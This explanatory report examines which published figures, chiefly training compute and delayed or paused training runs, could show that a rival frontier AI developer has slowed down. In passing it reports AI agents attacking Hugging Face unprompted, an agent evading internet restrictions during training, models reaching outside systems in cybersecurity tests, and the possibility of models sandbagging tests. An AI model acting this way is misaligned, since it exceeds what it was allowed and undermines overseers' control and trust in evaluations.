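# Which published figures would show that a rival AI developer has slowed down

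## What slowing down means and what would count as evidence of it

A frontier developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta, trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. In September 2026 the heads of several such companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, said that AI development needs to slow down, according to the Associated Press report *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* in the Los Angeles Times. Their companies compete for the same customers, and none wants to be the only one that slows down. A developer that would slow down if its rivals did therefore has to judge whether they are doing so, and most of what it can learn about a rival's internal work is what that rival chooses to publish.

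Two months later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the difficulty of deciding how fast to go without knowing whether other companies work to comparable standards. Journalists had already compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, as in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In that game, two players do best together by cooperating, but each does better individually by defecting, whatever the other does.

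The comparison is imperfect because, in a single round of the game, a player gains nothing from learning the other's choice, since defecting pays off either way. Information about a rival is worth having only if a developer prefers joint restraint to winning the race, or if the choice is repeated and each side can respond to the other's last move. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes forecasts of AI progress, touches on repeated choices. It suggests that companies could de-escalate in small steps once they all trust the same risk assessments, and that a single defection could send everyone back to racing.

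### The letter and the essay of 2026

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which more than 1,200 people signed. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Their one request was that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing. As The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, they wanted the ability to slow down but did not call for a pause. They also disagreed about what the tools should look like.

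OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, but neither promises to slow down in the statements that the blogger thezvi reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. OpenAI's statement is about a need that may arise "at some point in the future". Thezvi also quotes Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee, who wanted to start with more transparency about frontier training, internal deployment and the pace of progress, which is roughly what a rival would need to know.

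The second document, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), goes further and argues that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. One reason, he writes, is that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026 because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. The other is that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test without being asked to, and he fears what a more capable swarm with the same faults could do in six to twelve months. He proposes that companies host embedded evaluators (independent assessors with employee-like access) on an ongoing basis, that companies in democratic countries then agree on common standards and limits, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states.

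Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He thinks current models are worth studying, and that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it for alignment, which means making models pursue the goals their developers intend. He also says that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. A rival could therefore be pacing in his sense while it keeps training models, and an observer who looks only for halted training runs would miss it.

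### Four things that people call slowing

A company that says it has slowed down may mean that it will release a model later, that it will train one later, that it is doing less research, or that AI of a given capability will arrive later than it otherwise would. Any of these can happen without the others. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model, some launches and one full internal deployment but continued smaller-scale research, according to UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*.

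A later release is the easiest of these for an outsider to see, but it is the weakest evidence about capability. The model already exists, so the company's staff and its AI agents can work with it before anyone else can. If they use it to build the next model, development can speed up even while the release is postponed.

Postponing a training run delays a particular model, but researchers can keep finding better methods in the meantime, and the company can use them all when the run starts. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls this store of unused improvements a software overhang. He expects that it could lead to sudden bursts of progress once training resumes, and that other developers, including Chinese ones, could steal or otherwise pick up the methods before then.

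A company lowers its rate of research by putting fewer people, less computing power or weaker AI assistance into making models more capable, so the overhang grows more slowly. This is closer to what the advocates of pacing want, but it still concerns the inputs to research rather than the results. A company that halves its research budget will presumably drop its least promising experiments first, so its progress may fall by much less than half.

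The aim of slowing down is for developers to reach a given capability later. Lifland defines pacing as intervening to delay when developers build AI of a given capability level, and Amodei's extra year or two is the same kind of delay. Capability matters because the dangers they have in mind depend on what models can do. Safety researchers gain time only if a dangerous capability arrives later, and a late product launch or an idle cluster of chips does not by itself delay that capability.

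The AI Futures Project calls the pace of progress an imperfect proxy for risk. It would ideally have governments cap risk directly, though its members concede that this would depend on the judgement of assessors whom companies would try to influence. They add that extra time is more valuable at high capability levels, when the danger is greater and AI systems can do more of the safety research, whereas a constant limit on research computing power yields most of its extra time early on. A claim to have slowed is therefore incomplete unless the developer specifies which capability will arrive later.

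### The comparison that nobody observes

Altman wrote in September that AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times. Even full disclosure would not show how fast progress could otherwise have been, so an observer can only compare actual progress with a substitute for that pace.

Last year's pace is a poor substitute for the pace a developer would have kept without restraint, because that unrestrained pace may itself be rising. Suppose a developer would have moved twice as fast this year as last, but holds itself to one and a half times. It has slowed down, even though it looks faster than last year. Another developer may look slower because a large training run failed or its chips arrived late. That delay is real and matters to a rival, but the company will try to make up the lost time as soon as it can, so its slow year is no guide to the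 next one.

The company's own earlier schedule seems better for this purpose. But often only the company knows whether the original date was firm, and it can announce that it is postponing a run it couldn't have started on time anyway.

Forecasters use a model of AI progress instead. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies shift computing power away from capabilities R&D, the research and training that make models more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid self-improvement by AI, by a year. Such an estimate cannot be more reliable than the forecast of what would happen without the cap. Members of the AI Futures Project, which published the proposal on its blog, give median dates ranging from 2027 to 2030 for AI that fully automates software engineering. That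 three-year disagreement about the baseline is much larger than a delay of a few months.

### How a frontier model is made

The quantities that a developer can publish come from different points in the making of a model.

Work on a new model begins with experiments. Researchers train many small models to compare data, designs and training methods, then use what works best in the large model. This stage produces most algorithmic progress, which is improvement in methods and data that lets a developer reach the same capability with less computing power. A company can disclose what it puts into this stage, such as the number of people working on capabilities, the share of its computing power that they use, and how much of the work AI systems do. But it has strong commercial reasons to keep the resulting methods secret.

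Pretraining is usually the largest single job. The developer runs thousands of chips together for weeks or months while the model learns to predict data, mostly text. This stage provides the run's start and end dates and the training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, such as writing a program that must pass certain checks, and the developer adjusts the model based on its scores. RL adds to the training compute and is scheduled separately from pretraining. A developer can apply more RL to a model long after its pretraining ended, which raises the model's capability without giving the company a new pretraining run to report.

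Testing takes place during and after training. Staff, and sometimes outside evaluators, measure what the model can do and how it behaves, and the company may publish some of the results. A company often starts using a model internally while testing continues. It can disclose the date of this internal deployment, the uses it allows, and any waiting period, a fixed time after training when nobody may use the model for capabilities R&D. Once the model helps with experiments for its successor, the stages form a loop. If each model speeds up work on the next, the result is recursive self-improvement.

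Public release comes last. The date is then known, outsiders can test the model, and the company uses part of its computing power to serve customers. That computing power can also contribute to research. The AI Futures Project notes that a company could train on records of what its customers do, or have another firm generate training data with its model and send the results back.

Compute allocation, or how a company divides its computing power among these uses, is the only quantity that spans all the stages, while each of the others belongs to one or two. Outsiders can see release best and experiments worst, although the experiments under way now will shape models that nobody outside the company has heard of.

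### Effective compute

A simple identity connects what happens in experiments with what happens in training:

E = C × A

C is the compute used to train a model. A is algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year. If A is 3, reaching a given capability takes one third of the compute it would have taken in the base year. E is effective compute, the amount needed to train an equally capable model with base-year methods.

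Suppose that C grows fivefold each year and A threefold. Effective compute, E, then grows fifteenfold a year, or 225-fold in two years. If the developer freezes C but its researchers keep improving A at the same rate, E still triples each year and grows ninefold in two years. Progress is slower, because a gain that used to take one year now takes about two and a half. But an observer who follows only training compute sees no growth and may conclude that progress has stopped.

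The same arithmetic applies to a postponed run. If a developer waits three months while it keeps adding chips and improving its methods at these rates, the run can start with almost twice the effective compute it would have had on the original date. The developer has skipped a model but may then be back on its old path. Its loss depends largely on how much the skipped model would have helped with research in the meantime, and grows as AI systems do more of that research.

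The rates of five and three are round numbers for illustration, and the formula is a simplification. Researchers can't measure A directly, so they infer it by comparing models, and it can differ from one kind of task to another. The two factors also aren't independent. Researchers need computing power to find better methods, so a company that cuts the compute for its experiments will also slow the growth of A. C covers only the compute that went into the finished model, so a company can hold C constant and still use more compute for experiments than before.

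### How far a disclosure should move a belief

A published figure can make it more or less probable that a rival has slowed, but it can't settle the question. The likelihood ratio measures how much the figure changes that probability. It is the probability of seeing the figure if the rival has slowed, divided by the probability of seeing it if the rival has not. Multiplying the prior odds that the rival has slowed by this ratio gives the updated odds.

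Suppose a developer thinks there is a 25% chance that its rival has slowed, which is odds of 1 to 3, and the rival then announces a slowdown. If the rival has really slowed, the probability that it would say so might be 0.9. If it hasn't, the probability might still be 0.6, because an announcement is easy to make, pleases regulators and may induce others to slow. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, so the odds become 1.5 to 3, or 1 to 2, and the developer's estimate rises from 25% to 33%.

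With the same numbers, silence would have been more informative. A rival that had slowed would stay silent with a probability of 0.1, and one that had not would do so with a probability of 0.4. The likelihood ratio is 0.25, which lowers the probability that the rival has slowed from 25% to about 8%.

Whether 33% is enough depends on what is at stake. If a developer would lose twice as much by slowing alone as it would gain from joint slowing, then on a simple reckoning it should slow only when it thinks the probability that its rival has slowed is above two-thirds. To move from 25% to above two-thirds, it needs evidence with a likelihood ratio above 6. A disclosure that a slowing company would make with probability 0.9 meets that threshold only if a racing company would make it with probability below 0.15. The 0.9 is the same as for the announcement, so the disclosure is stronger evidence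 only because it is harder for a racing company to produce.

Several disclosures together can be stronger evidence than one, but multiplying their likelihood ratios is valid only if each disclosure would still be informative once the others were known. A press release, a blog post by the chief executive and an interview with him are close to a single piece of evidence. The ratio also depends on the claim in question. A postponed launch date is strong evidence that the release will come later, but it may be almost no evidence that the developer will reach a given capability later.

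### Five tests for a published figure

The probabilities in such a calculation are judgements. The same five questions help in making them for any quantity a developer can disclose.

1. Does the quantity track capability? Training compute leaves out algorithmic progress, and a headcount leaves out the work that AI systems do. The problem affects measures of the models themselves too. OpenAI has undertaken to publish the perplexity of its models, a measure of how well they predict the next word of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the measure is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports.

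2. Does it cover everything the company does? A true figure for one data centre or one training run is compatible with growth elsewhere. Lifland regards this as the weak point of almost any pacing scheme: a company can do what it has forsworn on computing power that nobody monitors. It could also use another company's models for its own research.

3. How late does it arrive? US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", according to Amodei, whom The Business Times' *Beyond our control* quotes. A figure that comes out once a quarter, or only when a model goes on sale, may describe a situation that has already changed. Early figures have the opposite fault, since a planned start date is a statement of intention and the company can revise it.

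4. Can the company game it? It may be able to meet a target without slowing. It could label capabilities research as safety research, a line that the AI Futures Project expects regulators to find very difficult to draw because most projects will be a mixture of both. It could train a model to underperform on the tests that matter, although the group thinks that auditors could probably detect this. The temptation grows once rivals or governments act on the number.

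5. Can an outsider check it? For some figures anyone can do so, as with a release date. Others require an auditor with access to the company's records and machines, and an auditor who sees only what the company selects cannot rule out that it has left something out. OpenAI's perplexity figures come from its internal code, and according to Diario TI third parties cannot verify them.

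## Training compute

A developer can calculate a model's training compute from the model's design or from the machines that trained it. The two calculations use different records, so an outsider who obtains both can compare the results, which isn't possible with OpenAI's perplexity figures.

### Two ways to count

A language model contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and processes text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. To predict one token, the computer does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. This gives the formula:

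C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A model with 200 billion parameters (2 × 10¹¹) trained on 20 trillion tokens (2 × 10¹³) takes 6 × 2 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these P includes only the active ones. The formula omits some computation that grows with the length of the texts, but the error is usually small. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) tested the formula on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. It gave 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed calculation.

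The calculation from hardware is:

C = N × H × U × L

A training run performs N × H × U × L FLOP, where N is the number of chips, H is the peak speed of each in FLOP per second, U is utilisation (the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve) and L is the length of the run in seconds. Utilisation is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. If 100,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second run at 40% utilisation for 100 days, they perform 10⁵ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

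These are two different runs, and the second is about 14 times as large as the first. The 100,000 chips could finish the smaller one, at 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, in a week. If a developer reported that figure for a run that occupied all of them for 100 days, a rival could reasonably ask why it took so long.

Erben and colleagues found that hardware-based and model-based counts of training compute differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average for 23 models with enough published detail. They recommend that developers report both, so that a much larger gap prompts an investigation. The hardware-based count covers everything the chips did, including any work unrelated to the model. The model-based count has a more precise scope, but it requires the architecture and dataset size, which companies guard more closely than their chip numbers.

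### Why regulators and forecasters use it

Companies have generally obtained better models by using more compute. Erben and colleagues describe a strong correlation between pretraining compute and how well a model predicts text. Compute correlates less strongly with average scores on practical tests, and it is a poor guide to performance on any single task. Erben and colleagues still consider it the best available measure of a model's likely capability before release. Developers can estimate compute before a run starts, and probably know one to three weeks before the final pretraining run whether it will exceed a regulatory threshold.

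Training compute also depends on scarce equipment. The compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, mainly because developers used more chips. A company can't assemble 100,000 advanced chips quickly or without being noticed, and the chips use a lot of electricity.

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, publishes a formula for that electricity in *Estimation*. The power draw of a training cluster is the number of chips times the power of each, times 1.82 for the rest of the server equipment, times about 1.08 for cooling and other losses in the building. Nvidia's H100 chip draws 700 watts, so a cluster of 100,000 needs about 138 megawatts.

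An observer who knows how much power a data centre can supply can estimate how many chips it could hold. Multiplying that number by the speed of each chip and the length of a training run gives an upper limit on the compute the run could use at that site. But the observer can't tell from the power figure what the chips are doing. They could spend 100 days on one large run, on thousands of experiments or on serving customers. If a company pauses a training run and gives the chips other work, the site may draw as much power as before.

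A developer can get past the compute limit of a single site by training one model across several. Lockwood, in *GPT-4.5*, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that no single cluster had enough compute to train GPT-4.5, so OpenAI had to spread the work over several. An observer would therefore have to monitor all of a rival's sites, including those it rents.

### How closely an outsider can estimate it

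When a developer publishes neither a model's design nor the hardware used to train it, Epoch AI has to rely on indirect evidence. For example, it estimated GPT-4's training compute from second-hand reports about the chips and the length of the training run. Epoch AI calls such estimates speculative and gives them a 90% confidence interval of a factor of 31 in either direction. For an estimate of 10²⁶ FLOP, that interval runs from about 3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

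Epoch AI's best category of compute estimate, "confident", still allows a factor of three either way, so if a rival halved the compute of its largest training run, the change would be within the error of even a good outside estimate. Part of the uncertainty comes from hardware utilisation, which Epoch AI assumes is 30–50% for large runs when the developer doesn't report it. Its breakdown of compute growth had utilisation estimates for only 22 models.

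The other kind of evidence is benchmark scores. Epoch AI fits a curve to models whose training compute is known, then uses it to estimate the compute that would normally produce a closed model's scores. This can help establish how large a model was, but is a bad way to detect a slowdown. If a rival held its compute constant and found better training methods, its scores would rise, and so would the compute estimate. Epoch AI tries to limit this error by comparing models of similar efficiency, and advises against using these estimates to study how compute relates to benchmark scores.

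Outsiders can sometimes tell which of two models used more compute without knowing precisely how much either used. Two OpenAI models are an example.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Before GPT-5, OpenAI increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT. At that rate, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. But GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, and still outperformed it on many useful tasks, including coding and search. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the reduction in compute to a change in where OpenAI put its effort.

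Until about September 2024, developers typically used a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, the stages that follow it, such as RL. Researchers then found better ways to train models to reason step by step. After that, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute, and took far less additional compute because post-training had used so little.

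Epoch AI gives an example in round numbers. If OpenAI spent $200 million on pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training, the new techniques might have let it reach the same performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies by benchmark.

This explains how OpenAI could use less compute, but not why it didn't apply the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5 and get something better still. Epoch AI's answer is that OpenAI didn't have time. Scaling up post-training takes many experiments and a supply of good training tasks, and the experiments are slower and more expensive on a large model. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he thinks OpenAI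 believed GPT-4.5's coding was worse than an Anthropic model's and regarded it as a disaster.

The compute used for the final training run probably fell from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 because OpenAI was in a hurry. But Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development, which includes experiments as well as final runs, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI concludes that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall than developing GPT-4.5, so a rival that saw only the figures for the two final runs would have been misled.

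Epoch AI expected the fall to be temporary. It cites an estimate that post-training compute grows tenfold every four months. At that rate, a stage that starts at 1% of pretraining compute matches it in eight months, after which further increases add substantially to total compute. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. But if researchers find another stage to expand that currently uses little compute, total training compute could fall again.

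### What goes into the total

GPT-5's final training run used only part of the compute that went into making the model, and there is no agreement on how much of the rest to count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) argues that developers should count everything they use to make a model, because a narrower rule encourages companies to move work into whatever the rule exempts. Erben and colleagues prefer to count only the computation that adjusts the final model's parameters or produces training material specific to that model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) take a position between the two.

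| Activity | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that a model generates during RL | Included under the general rule | Included | Included |
| Generating unpublished synthetic data | Included, even for discarded samples | Excluded if other models could use the data | Included |
| Training a larger "teacher" model | Excluded | Excluded, though running the teacher can count | Included, unless the teacher is another developer's open model |
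| Experiments and discarded runs | Excluded if they contribute only lessons for humans | Excluded | Included |

The first row matters because the formula 6 × P × D leaves out most of the compute in some kinds of RL. Suppose a model makes ten attempts of equal length at a task, and the developer trains it on one of them. Generating the attempts takes two operations per parameter for each token, or 20 for each token trained on, while training takes six. Applying the formula to the training tokens alone would miss about three quarters of the compute.

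AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to choose each move and only 10¹¹ FLOP to train on it, according to Erben and colleagues. Counting only the training steps would have captured less than 0.2% of the total.

Synthetic data is training material that a model produces. In an example from the European Commission, a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten must count the compute used to generate all 100. If the data is publicly accessible, the developer need not count the compute that produced it. Casper and colleagues see a risk that a company would publish part of its own work to exempt it, and suggest still counting anything the company released in the six months before the project began.

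In distillation, a developer trains a model to imitate a larger or more capable one, which can make the new model very capable for the compute used to train it. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3, whose Chinese developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. That figure excluded the training of DeepSeek-R1, the more powerful model from which V3 had partly learned. A company could similarly train a very large model, keep it for internal use and disclose only the compute of the smaller model it sells, so that its published figure fell while its largest training run grew.

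Experiments are the most serious omission for anyone trying to judge a slowdown. They used most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. Erben and colleagues leave them out because they advance the field in general and not one particular model. That is reasonable for a regulator who wants to know which models might be dangerous, but a rival needs to know about the general advances.

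The European Commission's exemption covers compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as compute used for research into more efficient training. It is unclear how the exemption would apply to experiments that AI agents design, run and learn from.

Counting compute across the whole programme would close most of these gaps, but one piece of research may contribute to several models, which makes its compute hard to assign to any one of them. Casper and colleagues accept that some cases will remain unclear. They propose that developers file itemised reports, with reasons for each exemption, for auditors to check. They would also set a separate threshold for cost, because a company can reduce its compute by paying people to write data instead of generating it with a model.

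They would exempt work that only reduces risks to society, if the company can justify the exemption. Erben and colleagues warn against such exemptions for training techniques, because those meant for safety can also make a model more capable.

### What the EU requires

Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to be as capable as the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Developers must also document the computing resources and energy they used and give these records to the Commission's AI Office on request. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). The Commission's guidelines on which compute to count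 are not legally binding, but it bases its enforcement on them.

None of this gives a rival the compute figure, because developers must publish a summary of their training content but need not publish the compute they used, and the European Commission must keep the data it obtains confidential. Even if the notifications were public, the threshold is too low for them to reveal a slowdown at the frontier. Both runs worked out above exceed it, so a company could cut its training compute fourteenfold, from the larger run to the smaller, and remain in the same category.

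The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%. That is accurate enough to decide whether a model is above a threshold, but not to detect a modest cut in compute. If the earlier and later figures both had errors that large, a developer's reported compute would have to fall by about 46% before the two ranges stopped overlapping. The developer may also choose its estimation method, and switching methods could produce an apparent fall about that large.

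### A smaller run and an unchanged one

If a developer discloses that its largest training run has shrunk, and an auditor confirms that it counted compute the same way as before, that run used less compute than its earlier largest run. The developer may be slowing down deliberately, but it may also have moved effort to RL experiments, trained a smaller model because customers wanted a cheaper one, or had too few chips.

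The size of the fall matters too. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as in the earlier illustration, a developer that halves the compute used in its largest run over a year still increases its effective compute by half. It would have to cut the compute to a third of the original amount to keep effective compute level.

A fall is therefore weak evidence by itself. Suppose a rival that had slowed would report a fall with probability 0.6, and a rival that was still racing would report one with probability 0.4. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, no better than for the bare announcement in the earlier example. The 0.4 is a judgement, but a very low number would be hard to defend after GPT-5. The 0.4 would be lower if the company also showed that its spending on experiments had fallen.

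An unchanged figure would mean that the developer had stopped scaling up its largest run, at least for the moment, while the trend is four- or fivefold growth a year. A company could do this for a year or two and still make rapid progress, with no intention of slowing. Epoch AI found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute. Their developers were competing intensely throughout, and the models improved a great deal.

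Training compute can more easily cast doubt on a developer's claim to have slowed than support it, because a large increase is more informative. A company that trains a model with five times the compute of its last one uses its scarcest equipment for months, which makes little sense if it wants to delay new capabilities.

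## Delays and pauses of training runs

A developer can delay a training run without shrinking it, or pause it and resume later. OpenAI and Anthropic both did this in 2026. A date seems easier to judge than a compute figure, but neither company stopped all its research, and most of what outsiders know about the pauses comes from the companies themselves.

### The GPT-5 statement of 2023

In March 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. An early draft of the letter included the claim that OpenAI was already training GPT-5. At an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was not and "won't for some time". In May he told a US Senate committee that OpenAI had no plans to start training GPT-5 within the next six months.

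Altman was probably telling the truth. He told the Financial Times in November 2023 that the company was working on GPT-5, and OpenAI announced in May 2024 that it had recently begun training its next frontier model. In the meantime, it released GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, and in September 2024 it released o1, its first reasoning model. A rival that took Altman's statement to mean that OpenAI's progress had slowed would have been badly prepared for these releases.

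Altman gave no date on which OpenAI would otherwise have started, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it was holding back or wasn't ready. His statement also applied only to a model named GPT-5, and OpenAI decides which model gets that name. It released the very large model that followed GPT-4 as GPT-4.5.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped RL training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI said in a statement on 18 August that it had used the time to secure its research environments and extend its monitoring. The two weeks were apparently over by then, but its largest planned RL run was still on hold. Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune (2026). In a later post, OpenAI said it had restarted the large run on 28 August. A rival can't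 work out how much progress OpenAI lost to the hold without knowing the run's size and planned start date.

OpenAI had also slowed work on its model Astra in early August because of what the model could do in cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the timing of the release had already been unclear. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay, but this doesn't show that the government checked it. The delay can't have kept Astra off the market for long, because thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts the model among the reasons Anthropic struggled against its competitors in the third quarter.

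OpenAI paused again on 20 September, this time more broadly, after an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. A week later, IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that the company had stopped training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, until OpenAI resumed RL training and the internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

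The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the public learned only on 23 October that training had resumed. A rival that relied on OpenAI's announcements would have believed for 22 days, twice the length of the pause, that OpenAI's most important training was still stopped.

Outsiders can check one result of the pause. OpenAI had set teams of AI agents to break out of its restricted environments, and they found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Brotli's maintainers have since published a record of the flaw and released new versions. The record and releases support OpenAI's account of its security work, but they don't show that the training chips were idle. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched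 those affecting its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the fixes.

On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's own researchers had raised safety concerns, and the company said it had to weigh the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI gave up sales, so the decision is fairly good evidence that it takes the problem seriously. But the decision is weak evidence about the pace of research, since OpenAI had already trained the model and its staff may still be able to use it.

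### Anthropic's pauses in 2026

In the summer Anthropic found that its models had gained access to outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the company suspended some of these tests and paused its higher-risk RL environments, the simulated settings in which a model attempts tasks. In a blog post at the end of August, Anthropic said the pause lasted several weeks. RL could continue in the other environments, and Anthropic decided which ones counted as higher-risk. How much the pause slowed Anthropic's progress depends on the share of its RL that took place in the higher-risk environments, which outsiders cannot estimate.

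The delay of 30 November concerns pretraining. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post, reproduces the passage in which Amodei announced it. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, because it had decided to require better alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted this. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026).

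Smaller-scale research continued, and Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the models already on sale were unaffected. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, though Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that it had kept updating its top models, Mythos and Fable, in recent months.

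Even the length of the delay is vague. A delay from November to January could last anywhere from 32 days (November 30 to January 1) to 91 days (November 1 to January 31). Amodei specifies at least six weeks, so the delay could be six to thirteen weeks, before any extension.

The best evidence that Anthropic really moved the run comes from its earlier S-1, the prospectus that a company must publish before selling shares on a US stock exchange. In the S-1, filed on 26 October, Anthropic disclosed that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model by more than a month. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post very critical of the company, takes this to be the same delay. The post's view is that something was moved, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

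The prospectus is less helpful about the motive for the delay. Anthropic told investors that it had delayed to protect its model weights (the learned parameters) and intellectual property from theft. Five weeks later Amodei also gave alignment as a reason, and described the delay under the heading "Pacing the Frontier". Thezvi had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not pace the frontier on its own. Even a company racing as hard as it can wants to protect its models from theft, and might accept a delay of a month or more for that reason alone.

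Embedded evaluators would be well placed to confirm the dates. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that some have begun working with Anthropic. But according to thezvi, the companies aren't giving evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to hide intellectual property. A company would presumably be especially reluctant to share its plans for an unreleased model.

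### The missing baseline

A rival can measure a delay only if it knew the original start date beforehand. The public learned that Anthropic had planned to start in November from the same essay that announced the move to January. Amodei could have written the same paragraph even if Anthropic had intended to start in January all along. The prospectus makes this unlikely, since it mentioned a delay before November began, but few companies that postpone a training run are filing a prospectus at the time.

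Tech Trenches adds that nobody outside Anthropic will see when pretraining starts, either. That makes Anthropic the only source for both the start and the end of the delay.

An older case shows how little outsiders can conclude about a delay when the developer has not published a release date. In 2024 Anthropic removed a mention of a forthcoming model, Claude Opus 3.5, from its website. A spokesperson called this a marketing decision, and Amodei said in a podcast that the company still planned to release the model but declined to commit to a timetable, according to a Bloomberg report that Willison (2024) quotes. Anthropic never released a model of that name. It may have found the model disappointing or too expensive to run, or it may have used the model's best ideas in something else. If Anthropic had said a year later that it had held Opus 3.5 back for safety, outsiders would have had no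 published date to compare with the claim.

### Ordinary reasons for a late start

Large training runs start late for many reasons other than restraint. The chips may arrive late, or the electricity company may be slow to connect the data centre. The developer may still be using the chips for RL on its previous model. Or its researchers may lack methods they trust at the larger scale, which is close to Epoch AI's explanation of why OpenAI didn't apply its new RL techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. In all these cases the developer would be delayed anyway, so it loses nothing by presenting the delay as a choice.

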